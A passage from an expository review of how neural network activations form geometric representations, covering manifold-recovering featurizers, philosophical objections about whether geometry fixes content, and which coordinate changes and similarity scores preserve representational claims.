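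This account could explain why sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model often produce different dictionaries, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. It also suggests a way to put the pieces back together. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each direction is active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1), then fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

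P(s) is proportional to exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The hᵢ account for how often each direction is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other directions. Directions that represent pieces of the same manifold should have a large positive or negative Jᵢⱼ, so the method groups directions by the magnitude of Jᵢⱼ.

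In a small test with three directions each for colours, weekdays and temperature, these links clearly separated the groups. So did a simpler measure of how often directions were active together, but the cosines that Engels and colleagues had used did not. On a whole dictionary, the method recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround, because many directions contribute to several concepts, which blurs the links.

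### Searching for whole manifolds

Newer methods make a block of several directions the basic unit of the dictionary. The block-sparse featurizers in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) limit the number of active blocks, but an active block can use all its directions freely, in positive or negative amounts. A block with two directions can therefore hold the whole weekday ring while counting as one unit toward the limit.

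On artificial sums of shapes, three versions of this method recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Two other methods, SMixAE and MFA, recovered 71% and 38%, which rose to 85% and 88% after Fel and colleagues modified them to work more like block-sparse featurizers. Fel and colleagues built the data from the kind of sum the method is designed to find, so these scores show that it works when its assumptions hold.

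Because nobody knows the right answer for real networks, they compared how many bits each method needed to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. On the image network DINOv3, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest. Even with 16 directions available, the average block used only about three dimensions.

Fel and colleagues also studied a well-known group of neurons in InceptionV1, an older image network, that detect curved lines at different angles. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of angles, and sparse autoencoders divide the range into still more pieces. One block covered all the angles from 0° to 360°, and its output traced a closed loop as the line turned, as expected of any network whose output changes smoothly. Finding all the angles in a single block, and in a simple form, is more informative. A plain circle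 accounted for 59% of the variation, and loops that wind around two and three times accounted for another 18% and 12%.

Other groups are developing the same idea. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a wide enough block can contain a whole multidimensional feature, and adds a penalty that removes dimensions a block doesn't need. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses information about objects to guide the training of blocks for images. In a comparison of four methods with 75 blocks each, its blocks responded most consistently to specific objects, such as baseball gloves.

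When researchers already know which concept they want, they can use labels to find its manifold. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) starts from the observation that linear probes can make more distinctions between points on a curve when it bends. Suppose the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a straight line. No single threshold can pick out the 1960s, because they lie between the other two decades. If the line bends so that the three decades lie at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), a threshold of ½ on the second coordinate separates the 1960s from the other two.

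Modell's method therefore searches for every function of a concept that a linear probe can predict, and builds the curve or surface from those functions. He applied it to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the locations of 17,381 places in the United States. The curve for time bent enough for linear probes to roughly separate the decades, and the surface for space bent enough for them to roughly separate many of the states.

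## The view that geometry cannot say what a state is about

Researchers call the ring in Mistral 7B a weekday ring because the activation vectors on it come from text about weekdays. Someone who had only the vectors could measure every distance and angle among them and still not know they were related to days. Sceptics think this is true of all representation geometry. In their view, geometry shows how states differ from one another, but something else has to determine what each state is about.

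### Turning the ring by one step

Suppose seven states are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and stand for the days of the week in order. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are 1.56 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. If we shift the assignment by one day, so that the state for Monday now stands for Tuesday and so on, the distances between days stay the same, but every state stands for a different day. The table shows this shifted assignment alongside one that reverses the order of the days.

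| Position of the state | Original reading | Turned by one step | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Monday | Tuesday | Monday |
| 51° | Tuesday | Wednesday | Sunday |
| 103° | Wednesday | Thursday | Saturday |
| 154° | Thursday | Friday | Friday |
| 206° | Friday | Saturday | Thursday |
| 257° | Saturday | Sunday | Wednesday |
| 309° | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday |
| Distance from Monday to Wednesday | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

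There are 5,040 ways to assign seven days to seven states, and 14 of them give exactly the same distances (seven rotations, each with a mirror image). The geometry therefore rules out all the other assignments but doesn't distinguish among these 14. If a state's content were only its position relative to the others, nothing would make one of the 14 the correct one.

The geometry doesn't single out weekdays either, since the same ring could stand for seven seats at a round table. The mathematician Max Newman argued more generally in 1928 that one can define relations matching any chosen structure on any collection with the right number of members. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accordingly describes such matches as easy to come by. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*,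 ask what could pick out the one system of representations that fits the actual world from indefinitely many coherent ones.

### Fodor and Lepore's case against similarity

Fodor and Lepore attacked Churchland's theory in their book *Holism* (1992), and the dispute continued for years. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) starts from the premise that similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect. Suppose a space arranges faces partly by nose width. If we replace nose width with the person's weight, distances in the space no longer predict which faces look alike. Something other than the distances must determine which dimensions are the right ones.

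They also argue that similar meanings can't replace identical ones. A theory of meaning should give the conditions under which a sentence is true. Nixon in a coma on his deathbed was similar to a dead man, but "Nixon is dead" was not yet true. The theory should also explain how a phrase gets its meaning from its parts. This works for "brown dog" and "brown cat" because "brown" contributes the same thing to both. Similarity doesn't carry over from one case to another in this way. Cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not similar to explosions.

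Part of the problem in that example is that the comparison switches from kinds of animal to danger. A geometric account with one fixed measure of distance rules out such switches, and two points that each lie within a distance of 1 from "leopard" can be at most 2 apart. But small differences still add up along a chain of similar meanings, though not along a chain of identical ones.

Explanations of behaviour that rely on similarity have the same weakness. Wanting a diamond and believing that a shop sells diamonds explains a visit to the shop, but believing that it sells imitation diamonds does not, even though manufacturers make imitations as similar to diamonds as they can. Fodor and Lepore add that a landscape with a tiger in it can look much like one without, and that noticing the difference is a large part of what minds are for. A defender of geometry can reply that training often pushes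 apart inputs that call for different responses, so the two landscapes could be far apart in a later layer. But then the distances depend on what the system has to do, as well as on what the landscapes are like.

Fodor and Lepore then ask where the dimensions of a space get their content. Suppose "dog" gets its meaning from its place on scales for furriness and size. "Furry" can't get its own meaning from its relation to "dog" without circularity, and placing it in another space starts a regress. The obvious reply is that furry things cause activity along the furriness dimension. But if causal links can give "furry" its content, they could do the same for "dog", and the space would be unnecessary.

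Churchland changed his theory in 1998 to avoid the regress. In the new version, which Shea (2003) quotes in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, the axes have no role in fixing content. A point gets its content from its position relative to other contentful points and its causal relations to stable features of the environment. This answers the question about the dimensions, but content now depends partly on causal relations, and Churchland still has to explain why position should matter as well.

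### Matching networks and matching meanings

Churchland thought that Laakso and Cottrell's method for comparing networks was a decisive answer to his critics. Fodor and Lepore reply that it does not answer their question, which was how minds with different beliefs can share a concept. The axes of an activation space are neurons, so a high correlation between two networks shows that creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. This is like showing that a jet and a diesel can both be engines. To answer their question, Churchland would have to show that networks in matching states also mean the same thing by those states, and Fodor and Lepore find no argument for this in his work.

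Fodor and Lepore use the concept of rock as an example. Suppose Ann's concepts differ only in hardness and weight, with feathers at (0, 0), turtles at (4, 0) and rocks at (4, 3). Ben agrees with her about both but also thinks rocks are far more animate than turtles. His space has a third axis for animacy, on which rocks score 12 and feathers and turtles score 0. On the dimensions they share, which are the only ones Churchland had suggested comparing, their concepts of rock match perfectly. Fodor and Lepore conclude that such a match doesn't preserve meaning.

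The example counts against that suggestion, but not against Laakso and Cottrell's correlation, which uses every axis of each space. Ann's three distances are 4, 3 and 5, and Ben's are 4, 12.4 and 13. The correlation is only 0.06, so the method does detect Ben's odd belief. But it doesn't settle how low the correlation can fall before Ann and Ben have different concepts. As Shea points out, it also compares whole layouts rather than single concepts, so a low score doesn't identify rocks as the source of the disagreement.

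Fodor and Lepore call the underlying difficulty the collateral information problem. One person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. No principle determines which of their beliefs belong to the concept of Nebraska and which merely accompany it. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Churchland's supporters can't use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to solve this problem. In Shea's account of the argument, networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, will almost certainly arrange their points differently, even when the points have the same content.

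This is a serious objection to how Churchland used the simulations. All the networks learned from the same colour samples, so the experiments held experience constant, although it varies between people. Laakso and Cottrell themselves limited their method to networks trained in the same environment.

Shea's own solution gives geometry a smaller role. Activation vectors that lie close together form a cluster, and each cluster counts as one representation. A cluster's reference depends on the system's inputs, outputs and training, and the arrangement of the clusters is not part of their content. Two networks can therefore represent the same colours with differently arranged clusters. This solves the collateral information problem for reference, but only by accepting most of what the sceptics say, since geometry identifies which states have content without determining what that content is.

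Churchland could instead refuse the demand for identity of meaning and accept that people only ever have similar concepts. Fodor and Lepore expected this reply, and also expected him to reject their list of what a theory of meaning should explain. They object that this would mean accepting a new theory that gives up the old problems without naming the ones it will solve. Shea defends a more modest version, in which identity of content is the limiting case that two networks would reach with a correlation of 1. Real networks never reach it, so psychologists have to generalise over similar states.

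That is a reasonable answer to the objection that similarity makes no sense without identity, but it doesn't help with the ring. If two networks have the same evenly spaced ring, pairing Monday with Monday and so on gives a correlation of 1, but so does pairing Monday with Tuesday, Tuesday with Wednesday and so on, which matches every day to the wrong one.

### Uneven rings and fixed points

Churchland replies to the symmetry argument more directly, holding that training is very unlikely to produce such a regular shape. The weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B is uneven, so a second ring with the same gaps in the same order would fit over it in only one way. But if the unevenness is an accident of each model's training, the best fit between two models' rings could match Monday with any day of the week.

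Other concepts are probably more useful for breaking the symmetry. The state for Sunday may lie closer to "church" than the state for Tuesday does, and rotating the ring alone would change such distances. A full version of the symmetry argument therefore needs a transformation that preserves distances across the whole space, which is much harder to find than a rotation of one ring. Researchers have successfully matched unlabelled points between image classifiers, which suggests that such transformations are rare, at least in those networks.

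This reply addresses which state in one network corresponds to which state in another, but it doesn't show that either network's states are about anything. Matching a network to the world requires choosing which things to include and in which respects to compare them. Newman argued that, without limits on that choice, a match is always available.

Little outside information is needed to fix which day each state on the ring represents. If something outside the geometry ties one state to Monday, the 14 possible readings fall to two, which run in opposite directions. Tying a second state to Tuesday leaves only one. The remaining states then get their content from their positions on the ring.

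Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar result from Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who drew small grid worlds in text characters and showed language models how a few spatial words applied to them. GPT-3, the largest model tested, could then apply related words that the examples had not covered, even in rotated worlds. Smaller models failed to generalise to new spatial words in this way. GPT-3 also did well at giving numerical codes for new colour names after seeing the codes for others. The examples linked a few words to grid worlds or colour codes, and GPT-3 could extend those links to other words by using the relations between words it had already learned.

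This is the most convincing reply so far, although it needs the causal links that Fodor and Lepore said it would. It also answers their question of why causal links alone don't determine what a state is about. David Hume described a person who has seen every shade of blue except one and can still imagine the missing shade from its place among the others. That shade has never caused anything in the person's mind, so the person's idea is about it because of its position, not because of a direct causal link.

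### Structure that a system uses

Fixed points don't explain why a pattern of distances should count as a representation. Many philosophers now answer that it does only if the system uses the pattern. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, describe structural representations as working like maps, and cite the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie as proponents. A city map shares a structure with the city, and someone can use that structure to find a route. Merely responding to something isn't enough, since skin darkens in the sun without representing the weather.

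Shea developed the idea in later work under the name of exploitation, and Williams divides it into two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity.** The relations among internal states must affect later processing. Suppose the colours of someone's neurons happened to mirror relations among things in the environment. The neurons would still not represent those relations by their colours, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron.
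- **Success relevance.** The match between the structure and the world must help to explain why the system succeeds. Distances in a frog's activation space might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used those distances, their match with the asteroids would not explain how it catches flies.

Cells in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Some models of route planning propose that the rat's brain finds a short route by running through these connections between cells before the rat moves. If these models are right, the match between the connections and the layout of the places helps explain why the rat reaches its destination.

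Causal sensitivity alone does not determine which day each state on the weekday ring represents. Suppose a model answers "Two days from Monday is" by moving two steps around the ring. This operation has the same symmetry as the ring. Under the turned reading, the prompt produces a state that represents Tuesday, the two steps lead to a state that represents Thursday, and the model outputs the word "Wednesday". The model's behaviour is the same under the ordinary reading.

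Success relevance separates the two readings. On the ordinary reading, the model gets the right answer because its states stand for the right days, whereas on the turned reading, it gets the day wrong twice and the errors cancel. The ordinary reading explains the model's success better, but it relies on the model's connection to the words "Monday" and "Wednesday". The fixed points are therefore still needed, and exploitation explains why a structure that has them counts as a representation.

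Language models raise a further difficulty, because text has a structure of its own. Words for similar colours tend to occur in similar contexts, so a model could rely on its match with the statistics of colour words, and its match with the colours themselves could be only a by-product. Which match explains the model's success depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but few people have heard. A model that outputs "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict the next word in ordinary text, but fails if its task is to name the capital.

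Williams looks for the task in the model's training, as biologists might look for the purpose of a frog's snapping in its evolutionary history. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, but the habit survived because they were usually food. In the same way, training on next-word prediction rewards probable words, and later training on human feedback can reward true answers. A model that only predicts text could still use a map of the world as a step towards its predictions.

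Williams proposes an experiment in which researchers change a layer's geometry to match either the real capitals or the cities that texts most often mention with each country, such as Sydney for Australia and Lagos for Nigeria, and see which change helps the model more. An existing intervention on models' internal maps of cities does not answer this question, because it tested only the match with real geography and scored answers by their truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text. On Williams's account, models trained only on text can therefore represent the world in principle, but it is still unknown which of them do, and in which domains.

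### Dogs, horses and agreement between networks

Causal links also face a problem, which Fodor described in 1987 and called the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs activate an internal state, and so do horses in poor light. The state could represent dogs and be wrong when a horse activates it, or it could represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. The problem affects causal theories of content, including Fodor's own, as much as geometric ones.

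Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to the Platonic representation hypothesis. They object to inferring that networks are recovering the structure of reality from the finding that their geometries are similar. They don't object to engineers calling any useful internal encoding a representation. Alignment scores can't support the inference by themselves, because they don't determine what any state represents. For example, two networks that both mistake badly lit horses for dogs could have identical geometries, and their agreement would not show whether they were both wrong.

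Landau and Keren recommend looking at what a system does with its states. Suppose a machine uses a state to decide which animals get dog food. If it gives dog food to a horse, it has failed, which is a reason to say that the state represents dogs. If a car uses the same state to brake for large animals, braking for a horse is a success, and the broader content fits better. Landau and Keren follow Shea in allowing that learning from feedback, as well as evolution, can give a system its function. On this approach, it makes little sense to ask what a point in activation space means before asking what the system is for.

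They also suggest that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, because larger models offer more opportunities for accidental alignment. But accidental alignment seems to be a different problem. Statistical corrections can remove accidental similarity, but even a perfectly corrected score would not distinguish a state that represents dogs from one that represents dogs or badly lit horses.

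Claims about shared geometry also raise the question of whether networks discover structures in the world or impose them. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, sorted five machine-learning papers by their apparent answers. Three treated structure as something that people or models construct, which Culcu calls structural idealism. The other two fell into different categories, and none of the five took the realist view that the structures are independent features of nature. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because one person did all the classifying and the selected papers were mostly about interpretability and explanation, with none on the Platonic representation hypothesis. The classification also does not help answer the sceptics' question, since the ring would have 14 readings whether the seven-day cycle is a human invention or a fact of nature.

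### How vectors could refer to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about computer programs that manipulate symbols. Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, since each definition leads only to more symbols. A language model seems to be in the same position with vectors, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding", including links to the senses and links to other words. They argue that only referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it represents, can solve the problem.

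*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also distinguishes this link from relational grounding, which concerns how a model's representations relate to one another. The geometry described in earlier sections is relational in this sense. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this geometry can contribute to reference but can't establish it alone, except perhaps for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions.

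The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Language models can meet the information condition indirectly, because they learn from text written by people who deal with the world. Similarly, people who have never been near enriched uranium can think about it because others have told them about it. For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to make a model's answers more helpful and accurate. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, its function depends on how the world is.

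The disjunction problem exposes a weakness in the argument about fine-tuning. Human raters reward answers they believe are true. In Williams's example, raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would go on rewarding "Warsaw". The training could therefore select a state for tracking what is true or for tracking what raters believe, and these differ only where the raters are wrong. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

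Feedback from the world would help separate the two. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models trained jointly on images, language and records of movement, in which some internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. A body or a camera isn't enough without this kind of training. They also think, more tentatively, that next-word prediction could be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the position on the board helps a model predict legal moves.

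They add that a model's states might have content that matches no human concept, because its training rewards different things from those that shaped human minds. This would matter for anyone who uses labels to read content from geometry, because a probe for true statements could score very well on a state that tracks what raters would accept rather than what is true.

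## Which changes of coordinates leave a representation the same

If someone rewrites a layer in new coordinates and adjusts a truth probe to match, the probe gives the same readings as before, but the angle between a truth direction and a sentiment direction can change. Both the readings and the angle are facts about the layer's geometry, so a claim that some geometry is stable is incomplete unless it specifies which transformations preserve that geometry.

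Suppose a layer has two neurons. Changing a statement from false to true moves its activation vector by (1, 1), and changing its tone from negative to positive moves it by (1, −1). These two directions are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the cosine of the angle between them is then 0.8. The next layer can undo the stretch by dividing its weights for the first neuron by 3, which leaves the output unchanged.

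Before the stretch, a truth probe with weights (1, 1) gave 2 for the truth arrow and 0 for the tone arrow. In the new coordinates, the probe's weights become (1/3, 1) and it gives the same readings, although the two arrows are no longer at right angles.

### The four parts of a claim

Yao and colleagues argue that a complete claim about a representation has four parts:

- an object, such as an arrow, a probe or a plane
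- a procedure that extracts the object from the activation vectors
- a property that the researcher asserts of the object
- a group of transformations that count as mere changes of description

Let φ be the representation, F the procedure that extracts an object from it, P the property of that object, and g any member of the group of allowed coordinate changes. The procedure must satisfy F(g·φ) = g·F(φ), so transforming the representation and then extracting the object gives the same result as extracting the object and then transforming it. The property must satisfy P(g·m) = P(m) for every object m, so it holds in all the allowed coordinate systems or in none.

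A common way to find a truth direction v is to subtract the average activation vector of false statements from that of true ones. If a change of coordinates turns every activation vector h into Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift, then t cancels in the subtraction. So v becomes Av, as a direction should under this change of coordinates.

Another method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the activation vectors vary most. Unlike the first method's line, this direction depends on how the axes are scaled. Suppose the activation vectors of four statements lie at the corners of a rectangle, (±1, ±2), so they vary most along the second axis. Stretching the first axis threefold moves them to (±3, ±2), and they then vary most along the first axis.

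Studies often combine several steps, and a single step can narrow the group of coordinate changes that leave the whole analysis the same. Yao and colleagues discuss a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues steered a language model towards truthful answers. Li's team compared several candidate directions, including a probe's weights and a difference of averages. In the two-neuron example, the probe and the truth arrow both start as (1, 1), but the stretch changes them to (1/3, 1) and (3, 1), so their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6. Li's team gave the chosen direction a length of 1, then scaled it by the spread of the activations along it. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve this construction, but uneven stretching does not.

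Anyone can satisfy the framework's rules by choosing a very small group or a vague property. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it holds.

### From affine maps to isometries

Three groups cover most claims in this field. Each one in the table contains the group below it.

| Group | Changes it allows | What stays the same | Example of a claim |
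|---|---|---|---|
| Affine maps | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Straight lines, flat boundaries, the dimensions of subspaces, and readings from adjusted probes | A flat boundary separates true statements from false ones |
| Similarities | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | All of the above, plus angles and ratios of distances | The truth direction is perpendicular to the sentiment direction |
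| Isometries | Rotations, reflections and shifts | All of the above, plus distances | True and false statements are 5 units apart on average |

The angles in the table are between arrows that connect activation vectors. A shift can change the cosine between the activation vectors themselves, as with relative representations.

Alignment scores, which measure how similar two networks' geometries are, also differ in which transformations they ignore. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, catalogue more than thirty of these scores. Four of the most common work as follows:

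- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes a weighted sum of the neurons in each network, choosing the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It repeats this with new sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, then averages the correlations.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each network's average activation vector, calculates the dot product for every pair of inputs within each network, and compares the two resulting tables. If the rows of X and Y are the centred activation vectors, the linear version is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.
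- Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to each input in both networks and gives the average share that the two lists have in common.
- Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of points to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains.

The next table compares the rectangle of four statements with three transformed copies of itself, using one nearest neighbour per point. A perfect match scores 1 on the first three measures and 0 on Procrustes distance.

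| Score | Quarter turn | Double in size | Stretch first axis threefold | Largest group it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | Affine maps |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | Similarities |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1 | 1 | 0 | Similarities |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 4.47 | 4 | Isometries |

The stretch reduces the overlap to zero because it changes every corner's nearest neighbour. The original nearest neighbour, 2 units away along the first axis, is now 6 units away, while the neighbour along the second axis is still 4 units away. Procrustes distance ignores shifts only if the researcher centres the points first, and the same is true of nearest-neighbour overlap when cosines determine the neighbours.

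A small change to how a similarity score is computed can change which transformations affect it. SVCCA, a popular variant of CCA, first discards the directions in which the activations vary least. Stretching the activation space can change which directions those are, so SVCCA, unlike CCA, is not invariant to all invertible affine maps.

### When a score ignores too much

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps can't tell networks apart when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. The proof assumes that the activation vectors are linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. The result applies to CCA, whose tolerance of these maps seems attractive because a later layer can undo them.

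As with whitening, the reason is that an invertible linear map can carry any set of linearly independent vectors to any other set of the same size. For example, one such map in two dimensions takes (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (5, 0) and (5, 1). A score that is unaffected by these maps can't distinguish the two pairs. Any two networks of the same width then score as if they were identical, even if one of them is untrained. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, such a score can't distinguish networks until the researcher has more than 4,096 inputs. Some image networks have layers with more neurons than there are pictures in their training data.

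Yao and colleagues apply this question to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation. If all invertible linear maps count as changes of description, convergence can be almost trivial on a small sample. If only isometries count, convergence requires matching distances, which is implausible for models with different widths and training objectives. Most existing tests fall between these extremes and allow similarity transformations, but this usually follows from the choice of score and is not stated as part of the hypothesis.

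Kornblith and colleagues also argue that uneven stretching matters because it affects training. A simple linear network trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Stretching an axis can therefore change what the network learns first, while a rotation does not. They found that networks trained from different random starting weights had similar directions of greatest variation. They conclude that a score should ignore rotations and uniform scaling, but not every invertible map. In their experiments, they could use CKA to match layers across separately trained networks where earlier scores failed.

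This is a good reason to use angles when studying what training tends to produce. It doesn't show that the angles affect what a trained network computes, because a later layer can still compensate for a stretch.

### Rewriting the weights without changing the output

Researchers who want to describe the function a network computes can't choose the group of coordinate changes freely. Some changes to the weights alter a layer's coordinates but leave the output the same for every input. Yao and colleagues require the layer's group to include every coordinate change produced this way.

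Attention layers allow many of these changes. Each head turns each word's vector into a query and a key, and the dot product between one word's query and another word's key determines how much information the head takes from the second word. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the inverse transpose of Λ leaves all these dot products unchanged.

For example, a query (2, 1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the first coordinate of every key by three and dividing the first coordinate of every query by three gives the query (2/3, 1) and the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dot products are still 3 and 1, but the keys were perpendicular and now have a cosine of 0.8. The angle between keys is therefore not a property of the function the network computes.

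*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this freedom for every head, along with a similar one in the weights that determine what information a head passes on. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) studies grouped-query attention, in which several queries share a key. It proves that if the weight matrices have full rank and the heads have distinct attention patterns, any two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by changes of these two kinds.

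Many language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each word's position, a method called rotary position embedding. The rotations act on pairs of coordinates, so fewer changes of coordinates preserve the model's function, but each pair can still have its own scale. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular, but tripling the first pair of coordinates in each raises their cosine to 0.8.

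This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works in practice, but two versions of a model with identical outputs could discard different words. They propose measuring the difference between keys k₁ and k₂ by its effect on attention:

d(k₁, k₂)² = average of (q · (k₁ − k₂))² over the queries q that occur

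This is the average squared change in the dot product when one key replaces the other. It is the same in all the equivalent versions because the change in the queries cancels the change in the keys.

The problem extends beyond angles to gradients, which measure how sensitive a network's result is to each weight (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026). Multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged but scales their gradients in opposite directions. A ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore change even though the heads still compute the same function.

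None of these changes affects a truth direction in the shared vector to which a transformer's layers add their output. Moving a factor from the queries to the keys leaves that vector unchanged, so it is no reason to reject claims about angles between directions in the vector's space.

Even a rotation can change the function that a layer of ordinary neurons computes. The activation function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, acting on each neuron separately, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives about (1.41, 0), which σ doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Reordering the neurons along with their weights preserves the function, as does doubling one neuron's activation if the next layer halves the corresponding weights.

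In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggest that this could justify studying individual neurons in such layers rather than arbitrary combinations of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) add empirical support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with the directions from sparse autoencoders. Churchland's view that the axes need no meaning of their own may therefore apply better to the shared vector than to the neurons.

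### What equal outputs guarantee

Function-preserving changes show that networks with the same outputs can have different geometries, but identifiability results limit how much those geometries can differ. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) covers models that turn context vectors and answer vectors into probabilities by the formula that Park and colleagues use. GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers are models of this kind. If two such models have the same width and give exactly the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map takes one model's context vectors to the other's.

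The proof uses the log-odds between two words, which equal the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two word vectors. Suppose models A and B agree on all probabilities and have two-dimensional context vectors. In A, the differences for two pairs of words are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the log-odds are the coordinates a₁ and a₂ of A's context vector. In B, the differences for the same pairs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the log-odds are b₁ and b₁ + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the coordinates of B's context vector. The log-odds must match, so b₁ = a₁ and b₂ = a₂ − a₁ for every text. One linear map therefore converts all of A's context vectors into B's.

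With d dimensions, the proof needs d pairs of words whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least d + 1 possible answers. Language models easily have that many. GPT-2, for example, can output about 50,000 different tokens (words and word fragments) and has far fewer dimensions.

So if a linear truth probe works on the last layer of one model, a rewritten version works equally well on the other. The angle between the truth and sentiment directions may still differ between the models, which is why Park and colleagues had to add a principle of their own to choose the causal inner product. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, where identifiability remains an open problem. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the real factors behind the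 data. It therefore can't answer the sceptics' question of what those representations are about.

### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the guarantee can fail even when the probabilities are extremely close. The paper measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for each answer. The average is weighted by the first model's probabilities, so answers to which that model assigns very low probability hardly count.

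The proof starts with a model that places the inputs for each answer near that answer's vector. A second model is the same except that some answers swap places, and their inputs move with them. Lengthening the answer vectors makes both models assign higher probability to the same answers, so their outputs converge while the arrangements stay different. In a simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the two models' representations stayed at 0.001 or below.

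Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The average canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55, although the models performed about equally well. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal. The researchers had also restricted the representations to two dimensions, which leaves little room to place each class near all the classes it resembles. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and representations.

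The guarantee does hold under a stricter measure of closeness, the distance between two models' logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This distance gives differences in the logits of unlikely answers as much weight as differences in those of likely ones. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove that a small enough logit distance ensures a high canonical correlation between the models' representations and preserves features that a linear probe can read.

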